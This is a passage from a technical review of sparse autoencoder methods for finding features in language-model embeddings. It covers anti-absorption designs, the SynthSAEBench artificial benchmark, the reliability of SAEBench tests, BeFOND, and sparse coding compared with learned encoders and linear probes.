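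The Matryoshka design had no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello, where the researchers could compare latents with known features of the board. At L0 values above 150, it did somewhat worse than other SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues give these results less weight because such L0 values are unusually high for the chess model, whose embeddings have only 512 dimensions. Even so, the benefit shown for first letters may not extend to every kind of feature.

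### Penalizing overlap

Absorption and composition both produce dictionary columns that are similar to each other. After full absorption, the "short" column has a cosine of 0.71 with the letter column. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a penalty for overlap to a BatchTopK SAE. At each training step, it divides the latents at random into groups of 8,192, squares each column's highest cosine with any other column in its group, and averages the results. Grouping avoids comparing all pairs at every step. With 65,536 latents, any particular pair falls into the same group in about one step out of eight.

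At an L0 of 70 on Gemma-2-2B, this reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with traditional SAEs. The resulting SAE explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK and about 2% more than a Matryoshka SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report a 6% improvement on a test of removing misleading correlations from a classifier, and results similar to those of traditional SAEs on other tasks.

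The method assumes that correct columns are nearly perpendicular, so for features like the months in the Wikipedia network, the penalty pushes the columns away from the true directions. The method also can't resolve every case of composition. In the experiment with four features, the researchers tried two penalties on the cosines between columns, and neither helped. The four diagonals are perpendicular or opposite, just like the four true directions, so a penalty on cosines can't favor either set.

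Newer methods apply their penalties more selectively. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalizes columns that a few components can reconstruct, instead of treating every similar pair alike. *C²R* (2026) scales its penalty by how strongly the latents activate, because a uniform penalty could destroy latents for rare features early in training. Adding C²R to OrtSAE improved results further.

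### Latents arranged in a tree

Matryoshka SAEs and OrtSAE discourage absorption without recording which latent is the parent of which. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each specific latent to a parent and lets it fire only when the parent fires. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", the letter latent must be active whenever the "short" latent is. A nested loss like the Matryoshka SAE's also requires the upper levels to reconstruct the embedding on their own, so the error rises if a parent fires only weakly.

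The tree has to form during training because nobody knows the right parents in advance. A child assigned to a rarely active parent may never fire. The method periodically moves such dead latents to parents that are often active or leave large errors. In one test, this reduced the share of dead latents at the third level from 8% to almost zero.

Cao and colleagues compared SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. The Tree SAE was about as good as a Matryoshka SAE at avoiding absorption and splitting, and slightly worse at avoiding composition. It reconstructed the embeddings better than the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs.

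The Tree SAE also found more convincing parent–child pairs. Earlier work had looked for latents that fire only when another latent does, but this can produce accidental pairs. In one Tree SAE, a latent for words like "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Cao and colleagues therefore trained a probe to detect the child's activity and required the columns of both latents to be among the five closest to the probe's direction. More of the Tree SAE's pairs passed this test than those of any other SAE they compared, though some still failed.

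The rigid structure has drawbacks. Despite the reassignments, Tree SAEs have more dead latents than other designs, and Cao and colleagues suggest replacing the strict firing rule with a softer one. Each latent also has only one parent, but a latent for "short" could belong under two, because the word starts with S and is an adjective. If that latent is a child of the adjective latent, the firing rule doesn't stop it from absorbing the "starts with S" feature.

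## A benchmark with known answers: 16,384 artificial features with correlation and nesting

Most of the artificial datasets in these experiments had between 2 and 50 features, and each research group built its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created SynthSAEBench as a larger, common test. It generates embeddings from 16,384 known features, many of them nested, so researchers can train any SAE on the embeddings and compare its latents with the true features.

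### Making one artificial embedding

Each feature has a frequency pᵢ and a direction. The direction starts as a random unit vector in 768 dimensions, which the researchers adjust slightly to reduce overlap. The software then generates each embedding in five steps.

1. It draws a number gᵢ for every feature from a multivariate normal distribution. Each gᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation matrix determines which of them tend to be high together.
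2. Feature i is provisionally present if gᵢ exceeds a threshold, which the software sets so that this happens with probability pᵢ. For a frequency of 2.5%, the threshold is 1.96.
3. Each present feature gets a strength from a normal distribution with a mean between 4 and 5 and a standard deviation that is usually below 1.
4. The software removes every child whose parent is absent. If several children of one parent remain, it keeps one at random, because an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. It also makes a child stronger or weaker in proportion to its parent.
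5. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength, adds up the results and adds a small constant vector.

Step 4 makes children rarer, so the software raises their probability in step 2. If a parent is present on 10% of inputs and its child should appear on 2%, the child needs a probability of 20%, plus a little more to make up for losses to its siblings.

The standard settings place 10,880 features in 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below the root, and each parent has four children. The other 5,504 features have no parent or children. Feature frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%, and an average embedding contains 34 features. A typical feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have similar overlap if it represented a billion features.

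Outside the trees, the correlations are weak. The correlation between two of the numbers in step 1 is a sum of 25 small random products, and its typical size is 0.05 under the standard settings. With a correlation of +0.05, two features that are each present on 1% of inputs appear together on about 1.4 inputs in 10,000, compared with 1 if they were independent. Salt and pepper, which were about as rare as these features, appeared together in 95 texts out of 10,000. Nearly all the strong co-occurrence in this benchmark therefore comes from nesting.

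Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features, though the exact number of features is unknown. This shortage of latents makes hedging likely, which they treat as part of the problem that a better SAE should solve.

### Five designs compared

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million embeddings each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs per setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1, although they reconstructed the embeddings poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but low MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs fell in between and had almost the same F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision for every design.

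The best F1 was about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled embeddings averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the embeddings contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly. In four of the five designs, a trained latent has the same form as a linear probe: it fires when a single dot product exceeds a threshold. Encoder weights that match the probes therefore exist, but training without labels did not find them.

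### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit is a classical method for representing a vector with a few columns of a dictionary. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found on images of handwritten digits that ordinary SAEs rely on nearly perpendicular features and have trouble extracting correlated ones. The team then built an SAE based on matching pursuit. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) further motivates this approach with evidence that models also represent hierarchical, nonlinear and multi-dimensional features.

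A matching-pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It activates the latent whose dictionary column has the largest dot product with the embedding, subtracts that column's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, for k steps in total.

The example of three directions at 120° shows why this could help. When features 1 and 2 both had value 1, one round of dot products gave only 0.5 for each. Matching pursuit assigns 0.5 to feature 1, then 0.75 to feature 2, then another 0.375 to feature 1. If it continues, both totals approach the correct value of 1.

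But the method can also choose a feature that is absent. Suppose the directions for thunder, rain and hail are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a report mentions only thunder and rain. Its embedding is (1, 1), and the three dot products are 1, 1 and 1.4, so matching pursuit selects hail first. A second step adds thunder with a value of 0.16. The two latents reconstruct more than 99% of the embedding's squared length, even though hail is not in the report and rain was not selected.

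Something similar seems to happen in SynthSAEBench. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases overlap, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. They concluded that its flexible encoding exploits accidental overlaps. In fewer dimensions, the columns cover the space more densely, so some column is more likely to lie close to the residual. Chanin had already found good reconstruction but poor benchmark scores on Gemma-2-2B in the blog post *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025).

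### Varying overlap and correlation

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, repeated the experiment with different numbers of dimensions. They kept 4,096 latents but did not scale a child's strength with its parent's. The average MCC over three runs was as follows.

| Design | 1,536 dimensions | 768 | 384 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
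| L1 penalty | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also had more dead latents at 1,536 dimensions, which may explain their lower scores there. At 256 dimensions, matching pursuit had the highest MCC of the five. In these runs, overlap damaged the matching-pursuit dictionary less than it damaged most of the others, although it may let matching pursuit reconstruct embeddings with the wrong latents.

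When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the correlation setting from 0 to 0.25, F1 fell slightly and MCC showed no clear trend. Explained variance increased for every design except Matryoshka, whose dead latents probably obscured the effect. The increase fits the earlier finding that merging correlated features improves reconstruction.

However, the sweep covered a narrow range of correlations. The software shrinks all the correlations if the shared part would account for more than 99% of the variance of any feature's number in step 1. As a result, the typical correlation is only about 0.08 even at the highest setting, which is little evidence about pairs as closely tied as salt and pepper.

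Making feature strengths more variable raised MCC but lowered F1, because weak occurrences of a feature are hard to distinguish from interference. With trees six levels deep instead of three, Matryoshka SAEs still had the highest MCC and F1, and matching pursuit still had the best reconstruction.

### Methods or the linear picture

SAEs fail even on artificial data that follow the additive model exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore argue that the possibility that language models do not represent features as directions is not enough to explain why SAEs fail on them. They attribute the failures to SAE architectures and training.

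In the blog post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes asking Anthropic's AI model Claude to improve SAEs on this benchmark. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional human input, it reached 0.97, about the same as the probes. One of Claude's improvements was an encoder based on a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2010. In the comments, Chanin suspects that many of the gains are specific to this artificial model. Even so, the gains show that the earlier F1 limit came from the methods rather than the data.

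The case is weaker for MCC because nested data leave a child feature's direction ambiguous, and the benchmark has 10,752 child features. Some of the shortfall in MCC may therefore reflect a limit of the data.

The benchmark also can't show that real models follow the additive model, or that a method that succeeds on the benchmark will work on real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features language models have, or how correlated, nested and overlapping those features are, so their settings for these properties are guesses. They also choose the feature directions at random, so features that co-occur are no more likely to overlap than others. In the Wikipedia network, by contrast, co-occurring words often had similar directions. The benchmark therefore contains few, if any, pairs of features that both co-occur and overlap as much as the months did.

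### Checking the usual tests

Developers who work with language models have to compare SAEs using indirect tests, many of which come from a collection called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used the artificial features to check three of these tests.

- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from only a few latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for one class and checks whether this harms the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes.
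- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the earlier test of how well removing latents for an unwanted property corrects a biased probe.

The study trained 35 SAEs, using the same five designs at seven values of L0, and ranked them by an artificial version of each test and by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a test's ranking matches the MCC ranking exactly, and −1 that it is the exact reverse.

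| Test | Number of latents used or removed | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

SCR and TPP are unreliable. The study included a perfect SAE, built with the true directions and exact values of 4,096 features. At the usual setting of 10 removed latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect one. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when the frequencies or strengths of the artificial features were changed, though each variation used only five trained SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 removed latents fell as the SAEs trained.

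Some results from the previous sections depend on these tests. The 6% improvement reported for OrtSAE came from SCR, as did the result that surprised Chanin and colleagues when they rebalanced the Matryoshka SAE. The disagreement between SCR and TPP in that case may have come from the tests themselves.

Sparse probing did better, but it can miss differences in SAE quality. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test also doesn't use the decoder, so shuffling the dictionary columns of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B left its score essentially unchanged.

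The most reliable test on language models was a version of sparse probing with 113 classification tasks. When the classifier can use only one latent, a difference of 0.004 in accuracy is enough to distinguish two SAEs after evaluating each once, according to the study. The study's threshold is the same for the overall score on RAVEL, which tests whether changing one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, leaves its other attributes unchanged. RAVEL needs a real language model, so its scores could not be compared with true recovery.

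### Latents that compete

Vafaii and colleagues used both the artificial benchmark and these two tests to evaluate BeFOND, a method that replaces the encoder with repeated calculations on each embedding. Every latent i has a probability rᵢ of being active. If dᵢ is its dictionary column and the noise has variance 1 in each dimension, the evidence for the latent is

dᵢ · h − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ) rⱼ

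The last term subtracts what other latents already account for. The evidence for latent i changes as their probabilities change, so the method repeats the calculation several times.

Statisticians call this explaining away. In Vafaii and colleagues' example, rain and a sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10%, and either can wet the lawn, but only rain wets the roof. When the lawn is wet and the roof reading is ambiguous, the exact probability of each cause is 29%. If the roof is clearly wet, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%, even though the lawn is equally wet. For the same change in the roof reading, BeFOND lowers the sprinkler's probability from 23% to 2%, while an encoder with the best single dot product for each cause lowers it only from 14% to 6%.

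Vafaii and colleagues proved that no function of a single dot product gives the exact probability that a feature is on if its direction partly overlaps another's. The proof assumes that features are either on or off and that the embedding contains random noise. A single dot product can still give a good approximation, as with the probes, which reached an F1 of 0.974.

BeFOND also trains the dictionary with the natural gradient, which measures an update by how much it changes the model's probabilities rather than its weights. Under ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a dictionary column is proportional to how often its latent is active, so a feature present on 0.05% of inputs is learned about 800 times more slowly than one present on 40%. Vafaii and colleagues proved that, in an idealized case, the natural gradient lets rare and common features be learned at the same rate.

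They then gave every method 16,384 latents, enough for all the features. The F1 scores below are averages over all true features, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.88. The first seven rows are averages over three runs, and each revised version had one run.

| Method | MCC | F1 | F1 on the rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
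| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| L1 penalty | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Repeated inference, ordinary learning | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, revised | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| Matryoshka, revised | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |
| JumpReLU, revised | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |

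The revised versions used better ways of preventing or reviving dead latents, a different learning-rate schedule and a new L0. Their large gains are further evidence that training methods caused much of the original failure. Matching pursuit also did far better than its results with 4,096 latents suggested. The earlier shortage of latents may partly explain why it tended to use the wrong ones, since it had to fit features that had no column of their own.

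With 4,096 latents, BeFOND's MCC was 0.81 at 768 dimensions and 0.80 at 384, higher than any other method compared. Competition between latents was essential when overlap was strong. Adding it raised MCC from 0.28 to 0.69 in a separate test at 256 dimensions.

Some of BeFOND's assumptions suit this benchmark. BeFOND treats each latent as on or off, and the strength of an artificial feature typically varies by little more than a tenth of its mean. Turning off the scaling between parents and children made the strengths even more uniform. On/off latents also make nested features less ambiguous, because a parent's latent can't take a larger value when its child is present. However, BeFOND's prior treats features as independent. The competition handles overlap between feature directions, and Vafaii and colleagues leave dependencies between latents to future work.

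The method also worked on Gemma-2-2B, where researchers do not control the strengths and correlations of features. Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths on 50 million tokens from layer 12.

| Method | One-latent accuracy, 16,384 latents | One-latent accuracy, 524,288 latents | RAVEL, 16,384 latents | RAVEL, 524,288 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.729 | 0.748 |
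| Matryoshka | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.731 | 0.743 |
| BeFOND | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.827 |

BeFOND's advantage in one-latent accuracy is too small to matter at the narrowest width, but well above the 0.004 threshold at the widest. Its RAVEL advantage is large at both widths. At the widest setting, BeFOND also outperformed a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion tokens, which scored 0.774 and 0.756 on the two tests, although BeFOND and the SAE used differently processed embeddings. Repeated inference with ordinary learning did worse than BatchTopK on both tests, so iteration alone does not explain the gains.

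When the classifiers could use five latents, BeFOND's advantage almost disappeared. At the widest setting, its accuracy was 0.817, compared with 0.814 for BatchTopK. Training BeFOND currently takes about 12 to 14 times as long as training a BatchTopK SAE on the same data.

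## New combinations of familiar concepts: learned encoders against sparse coding

A text about Christmas in July combines two familiar features that rarely occur together. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, uses this example to explain why a model may need to read features without relying on their usual context. A trained readout can also come to depend on that context. If nearly every training text about Christmas also mentions December, the readout may respond partly to December.

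Sparse coding avoids this particular problem by running a separate search for each embedding to find a few feature directions that add up to it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse coding with linear probes and SAEs on feature combinations that never occurred in training.

### Linear storage without a linear readout

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. A model represents features linearly if its embeddings follow the additive model. The features are linearly accessible if each has a fixed vector whose dot product with the embedding gives the feature's value to within a small error.

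Overlap alone doesn't prevent a linear probe from isolating a feature. If features 1 and 2 have directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the probe (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with w₁ and 0 with w₂, so it recovers feature 1 exactly. With more features than dimensions, such a probe may not exist. For three directions 120° apart in a plane, a probe that isolates one feature would have to be perpendicular to the other two directions, and only the zero vector is.

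The embedding still determines all three values if values are never negative and at most two features are active. The directions divide the plane into three sectors, one for each pair of features, so the sector containing the embedding shows which pair is active.

A linear probe can classify every training example correctly and still fail on a new combination of features. Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3, and the probe is meant to detect whether f₁ exceeds 0.5. The probe vector (1, 1/√3) has dot products of 1, 0 and −1 with the three feature directions, so its output is f₁ − f₃. In training, f₁ or f₃ is always zero, so a threshold of 0.5 produces no errors. But if f₁ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.8, the output is only 0.1. When both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, accuracy on the new pair is 62.5%, and the probe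 misses three quarters of the cases where f₁ exceeds 0.5. Barin Pacela and colleagues derived the accuracy for a family of such examples, in which all the errors are misses.

### 920 dimensions or 20,000

A linear readout that has to work for every combination needs many dimensions. If k features are active and each adds at most ε/k to the readout of another, the total interference stays below ε. Fitting n directions that overlap so little takes a number of dimensions proportional to (k/ε)² log n. Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions and probes can do much better. Adding an offset and an activation function to each probe doesn't help much either. A sparse search can manage with far fewer dimensions. Leaving out constants, the two requirements are

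sparse recovery: m ≈ k ln(n/k)

linear recovery: m ≈ (k²/ln k) × ln(n/k)

For a million features with 100 active at once, the formulas give about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. Barin Pacela and colleagues point out that a typical language model's 4,096 dimensions would be enough for the first but not the second.

These figures are only illustrative. With the constant of 2 that Barin Pacela and colleagues use elsewhere, sparse recovery needs about 1,840 dimensions, which still fits comfortably. The figure of 20,000 is less reliable, because the lower bound behind it applies only when the error tolerance is above √5 × k^1.5/√n, which is 2.2 in this example. Features in the theorem have values between −1 and 1, so a readout that always returned zero would meet that tolerance.

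The quadratic requirement is also for the worst possible combination. Vompa proved that if feature directions are random, a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough for any one combination with high probability. For the same million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions without noise. The construction by Garg and colleagues, which covers every combination, gives about 2.6 million. Both numbers are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. Linear probes could therefore do well on most inputs, but Vompa's proof assumes random directions, which excludes features like "Christmas" and "December", whose directions overlap because they co-occur.

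### When a sparse search can succeed

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a small number of measurements, supplies conditions for the search to work. Let the feature directions be the columns of a matrix W, and let f be the list of feature values, called the code, so that h = Wf. The matrix has the restricted isometry property of order s if, for some δ below 1,

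(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Wf‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

for every code f with at most s nonzero entries. In other words, turning a sparse code into an embedding roughly preserves its length. To distinguish any two codes with k active features, the property must hold at order 2k, because the difference between them can have 2k nonzero entries. The property then ensures that this difference never disappears in the embedding.

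The thunder, rain and hail example fails this condition. The embedding (1, 1) equals both thunder plus rain and 1.25 times hail plus 0.25 times thunder, so the embedding alone is not enough to determine which pair is present.

Overlap raises δ. If two directions have cosine c, the code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2, while its embedding has a squared length of 2 − 2c, so δ must be at least c. One standard guarantee for recovery with an L1 penalty requires δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Neighboring months on a perfect circle have a cosine of 0.87, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, although a search might still separate them.

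Random directions have the property with high probability if m is at least about 2k ln(n/k). The number of features, n, can therefore be very large, but the number active at once, k, is more limited. Barin Pacela and colleagues put the maximum k at about 185 for 10 million features in 4,096 dimensions. The same formula gives about 130 for a million features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. That is fewer than the 200–250 active latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for one of the model's layers, so even sparse recovery may have little margin.

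### Finding a code for one embedding

Trying every combination takes too long even when W is known. With 100 features and ten active, there are about 17 trillion possibilities. Sparse coding instead looks for the code that minimizes

½‖h − Wf‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts with every value at zero and repeats three steps.

1. Compute the part of the embedding that the current code fails to explain, r = h − Wf.
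2. Take the dot product of r with every feature direction, and add a fixed fraction η of the result to that feature's value.
3. Move each value toward zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. If features can't be negative, also replace negative values with zero.

In the plane with three directions, the new pair f₁ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.8 gives the embedding (0.5, −0.69). Its dot products with the three directions are 0.5, −0.85 and 0.35. With η = 2/3 and a negligible penalty, the code is (0.33, 0, 0.23) after one round of ISTA, (0.52, 0, 0.42) after two and (0.89, 0, 0.79) after ten. ISTA finds the new pair as easily as a familiar one because it uses only the embedding and the directions.

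FISTA converges faster than the basic version because it also extrapolates from the last two estimates. Barin Pacela and colleagues ran it for at least 100 rounds on each embedding.

An SAE replaces the search with a single learned step. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an approximation to sparse coding. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using a learned encoder instead of the best sparse code. In the plane, the correct value of feature 1 is the larger of two dot products, h · (1, 1/√3) and h · (1, −1/√3), or zero if both are negative. A standard latent computes only one dot product, so it can be right for one pair and wrong for the other. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that such encoders cannot avoid the gap when there are more features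 than dimensions and at least two can be active, even if exact sparse recovery is possible.

A more powerful encoder can match sparse coding on the combinations it was trained on and still fail on new ones. Barin Pacela and colleagues gave an SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units and trained it on two of the three possible pairs of concepts. It recovered those pairs almost perfectly. When they tested it on the third pair, it represented every embedding using the pairs from training.

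Sparse coding needs a dictionary, which in practice is also learned from data. Classical dictionary learning alternates between finding codes for the training embeddings with the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary's columns to reduce the reconstruction error with those codes. Sparse coding therefore still depends on training data, but only through the dictionary. The theorems on unique dictionaries concern the harder problem of learning the dictionary, while restricted isometry concerns recovering codes with a known one.

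### Withholding combinations from training

Barin Pacela and colleagues tested these methods on artificial embeddings with random feature directions. Most tests had ten active features per input, each with a random value between 0 and 1. During training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list. Inputs without feature 1 could contain any of the others. In the test data, feature 1 appeared only with features from the second half. A classifier trained on each method's codes had to decide whether feature 1's value exceeded 0.5.

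The study varied the number of features from 50 to 10,000 and used 5,000 training samples. The number of dimensions followed the formula for sparse recovery, so 100 features had 47 dimensions. The MCC in this study correlates recovered feature values with true ones across samples, instead of comparing directions. The MCC values in the table are for familiar combinations.

| Method | MCC, 100 features | MCC, 10,000 features | Accuracy on new combinations |
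|---|---|---|---|
| FISTA with the true dictionary | At least 0.95 | At least 0.95 | About 0.97 |
| Classical dictionary learning with FISTA | About 0.98 | About 0.3 | Up to 0.92 with 500 features or fewer |
| SAEs | 0.2–0.5 | 0.2–0.5 | No consistent gain over raw embeddings |

The paper's conclusion gives a lower minimum MCC of 0.83 with the true dictionary. Even so, the results with that dictionary show that the embeddings contain enough information to recover new combinations at every size tested.

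The linear probe had labels for all the features, but its MCC fell to about 0.07 as their number grew. Its accuracy on the question about feature 1 fell much less. With 500 features or fewer, the probe's accuracy on new combinations was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for classical dictionary learning. With more than 500, the probe did better. A readout can thus remain useful for one feature even when its values for most other features are poor.

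Classical dictionary learning scored similarly on familiar and new combinations, even where both scores were low, so its failure at 10,000 features came from a poor dictionary rather than from the unfamiliar combinations. SAEs did noticeably worse on new combinations than on familiar ones.

More data helped classical dictionary learning but not the SAEs. With 100 features, dictionary learning's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. SAEs with ReLU or TopK leveled off around 0.35–0.45, even with 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. On new combinations, dictionary learning reached an accuracy of 0.88 once it had 1,000 samples, while the linear probe reached 0.68 and the SAEs did worse.

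A shortage of examples may also explain the failure at larger sizes. The number of samples stayed at 5,000, so each feature was active in about 500 samples when there were 100 features, but in only about five when there were 10,000. Dictionary learning had already struggled in the smaller test when each feature was active in about ten samples. The failure could therefore have come from the size of the dictionary, the shortage of examples, or both. The test with more data doesn't resolve this because it used only 100 features.

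### Replacing the encoder

An SAE's poor codes could come from its encoder, its dictionary or both. To find out which, Barin Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They started FISTA once from zero and once from the encoder's output.

For most SAEs, this made little difference. All three procedures had an MCC of about 0.15–0.4, while classical dictionary learning, which found its own dictionary, reached 0.75–0.95 where it worked. Both starting points gave the same result after 100 rounds, as expected, because the objective has no misleading local minima once the dictionary is fixed. Barin Pacela and colleagues concluded that the main fault was in the dictionary the SAEs had learned.

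The columns had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. With 100 features, the columns from classical dictionary learning had an average cosine above 0.9 with the true directions, and most SAEs scored lower. With 5,000 features, the averages were only about 0.2–0.35 for both approaches. The formula gives about 125 dimensions for 5,000 features. In 125 dimensions, a random vector typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.35 with the closest of 5,000 random directions, so neither approach seems to have learned much about the true dictionary in this case.

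The SAEs were trained with a penalty of 0.0001, while FISTA used 0.1, so the researchers also varied FISTA's penalty. At 5,000 features, the best setting raised MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below the 0.95 that FISTA reached with the true dictionary.

TopK is an exception to the general conclusion. With 100 features, its dictionary columns had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA using this dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations, whereas the TopK SAE's own codes had leveled off at 0.35–0.45 in the test with more data. Only about half the latents the SAE activated were correct. TopK's encoder seems to have been a bigger problem than its dictionary at this number of features.

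The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may also have been poorly trained. With 100 features in total, they activated about 90% of their latents on each input, although only ten features were present. This suggests that their training penalty was too weak, and varying FISTA's penalty afterwards couldn't fix the dictionaries they had learned. All the SAEs here also trained on at most 100,000 embeddings, far fewer than those in SynthSAEBench. O'Neill and colleagues found a smaller gap in a test with 16 features in eight dimensions, where sparse coding's MCC was roughly 10% higher than an SAE's for both the codes and the dictionary.

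The evidence that a good dictionary matters is still strong. On Gemma-2-2B, for instance, BeFOND's repeated inference beat BatchTopK only when combined with BeFOND's better learning method.

An SAE's dictionary can also be a useful starting point for classical dictionary learning. With 100 features, starting from the TopK dictionary raised MCC from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds of updates. A random dictionary started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. The advantage disappeared at 5,000 features.

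### Sparse coding on real models

Barin Pacela and colleagues also applied dictionary learning to embeddings from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using the text classification tasks in SAEBench. For Pythia, they trained dictionaries with 2,048 columns on only 50,000 tokens and tested them on eight datasets. These tasks use sparse probing, which can't show whether a dictionary has the right directions. SAEBench also doesn't withhold chosen combinations of features from training.

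O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,896 columns on embeddings of 406 million tokens from GPT-2 small, then compared how easy the latents were to interpret. A language model described each latent from examples, and a second instance used the description to predict which other examples would activate it. Sparse coding and an ordinary SAE both had a median F1 of about 0.6, while an SAE with an extra encoder layer reached 0.83. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained the sparse-coding method poorly. The result is encouraging for more powerful encoders, but a latent can be easy to describe on familiar text and still fail on a new combination of familiar concepts.

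Vompa tested encoders that refine their codes over several steps. On embeddings from CLIP, an image model, a one-step TopK SAE explained 70% of the variance. An encoder that repeatedly corrected its code and kept only the largest values explained 76% after 16 steps, as did matching pursuit after 32. On the language model Qwen3-4B, all the methods explained about 99.9%, but replacing the model's embeddings with the reconstructions increased its prediction loss by 0.10 for TopK, 0.13 for the 16-step encoder and 0.04 for matching pursuit. Extra steps therefore don't always help, and matching pursuit's results on SynthSAEBench showed that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features.

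Nobody has the true dictionary of a language model, so the nearly perfect results with FISTA are an upper bound that no one can currently reach in practice. Computation is another obstacle, because one round of ISTA takes about as much arithmetic as encoding and decoding an embedding with an SAE, and a search may need 100 rounds. In the artificial tests, classical dictionary learning took about as long as training an SAE for up to 1,000 features, but its running time rose to as much as 6,000 seconds at larger sizes. The largest SAEs have tens of millions of latents, and Klindt and colleagues consider it an open question which sparse-coding algorithms could work at that scale.

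## Sentences and biographies in which labelled concepts are made to correlate

Generated text is a compromise between artificial embeddings, whose features are known, and ordinary text. Researchers can write sentences with known properties, control how often two of them occur together, and pass the sentences through a real model.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a grammar that picks sentence patterns and words at random to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" has the labels active, present, positive and science.

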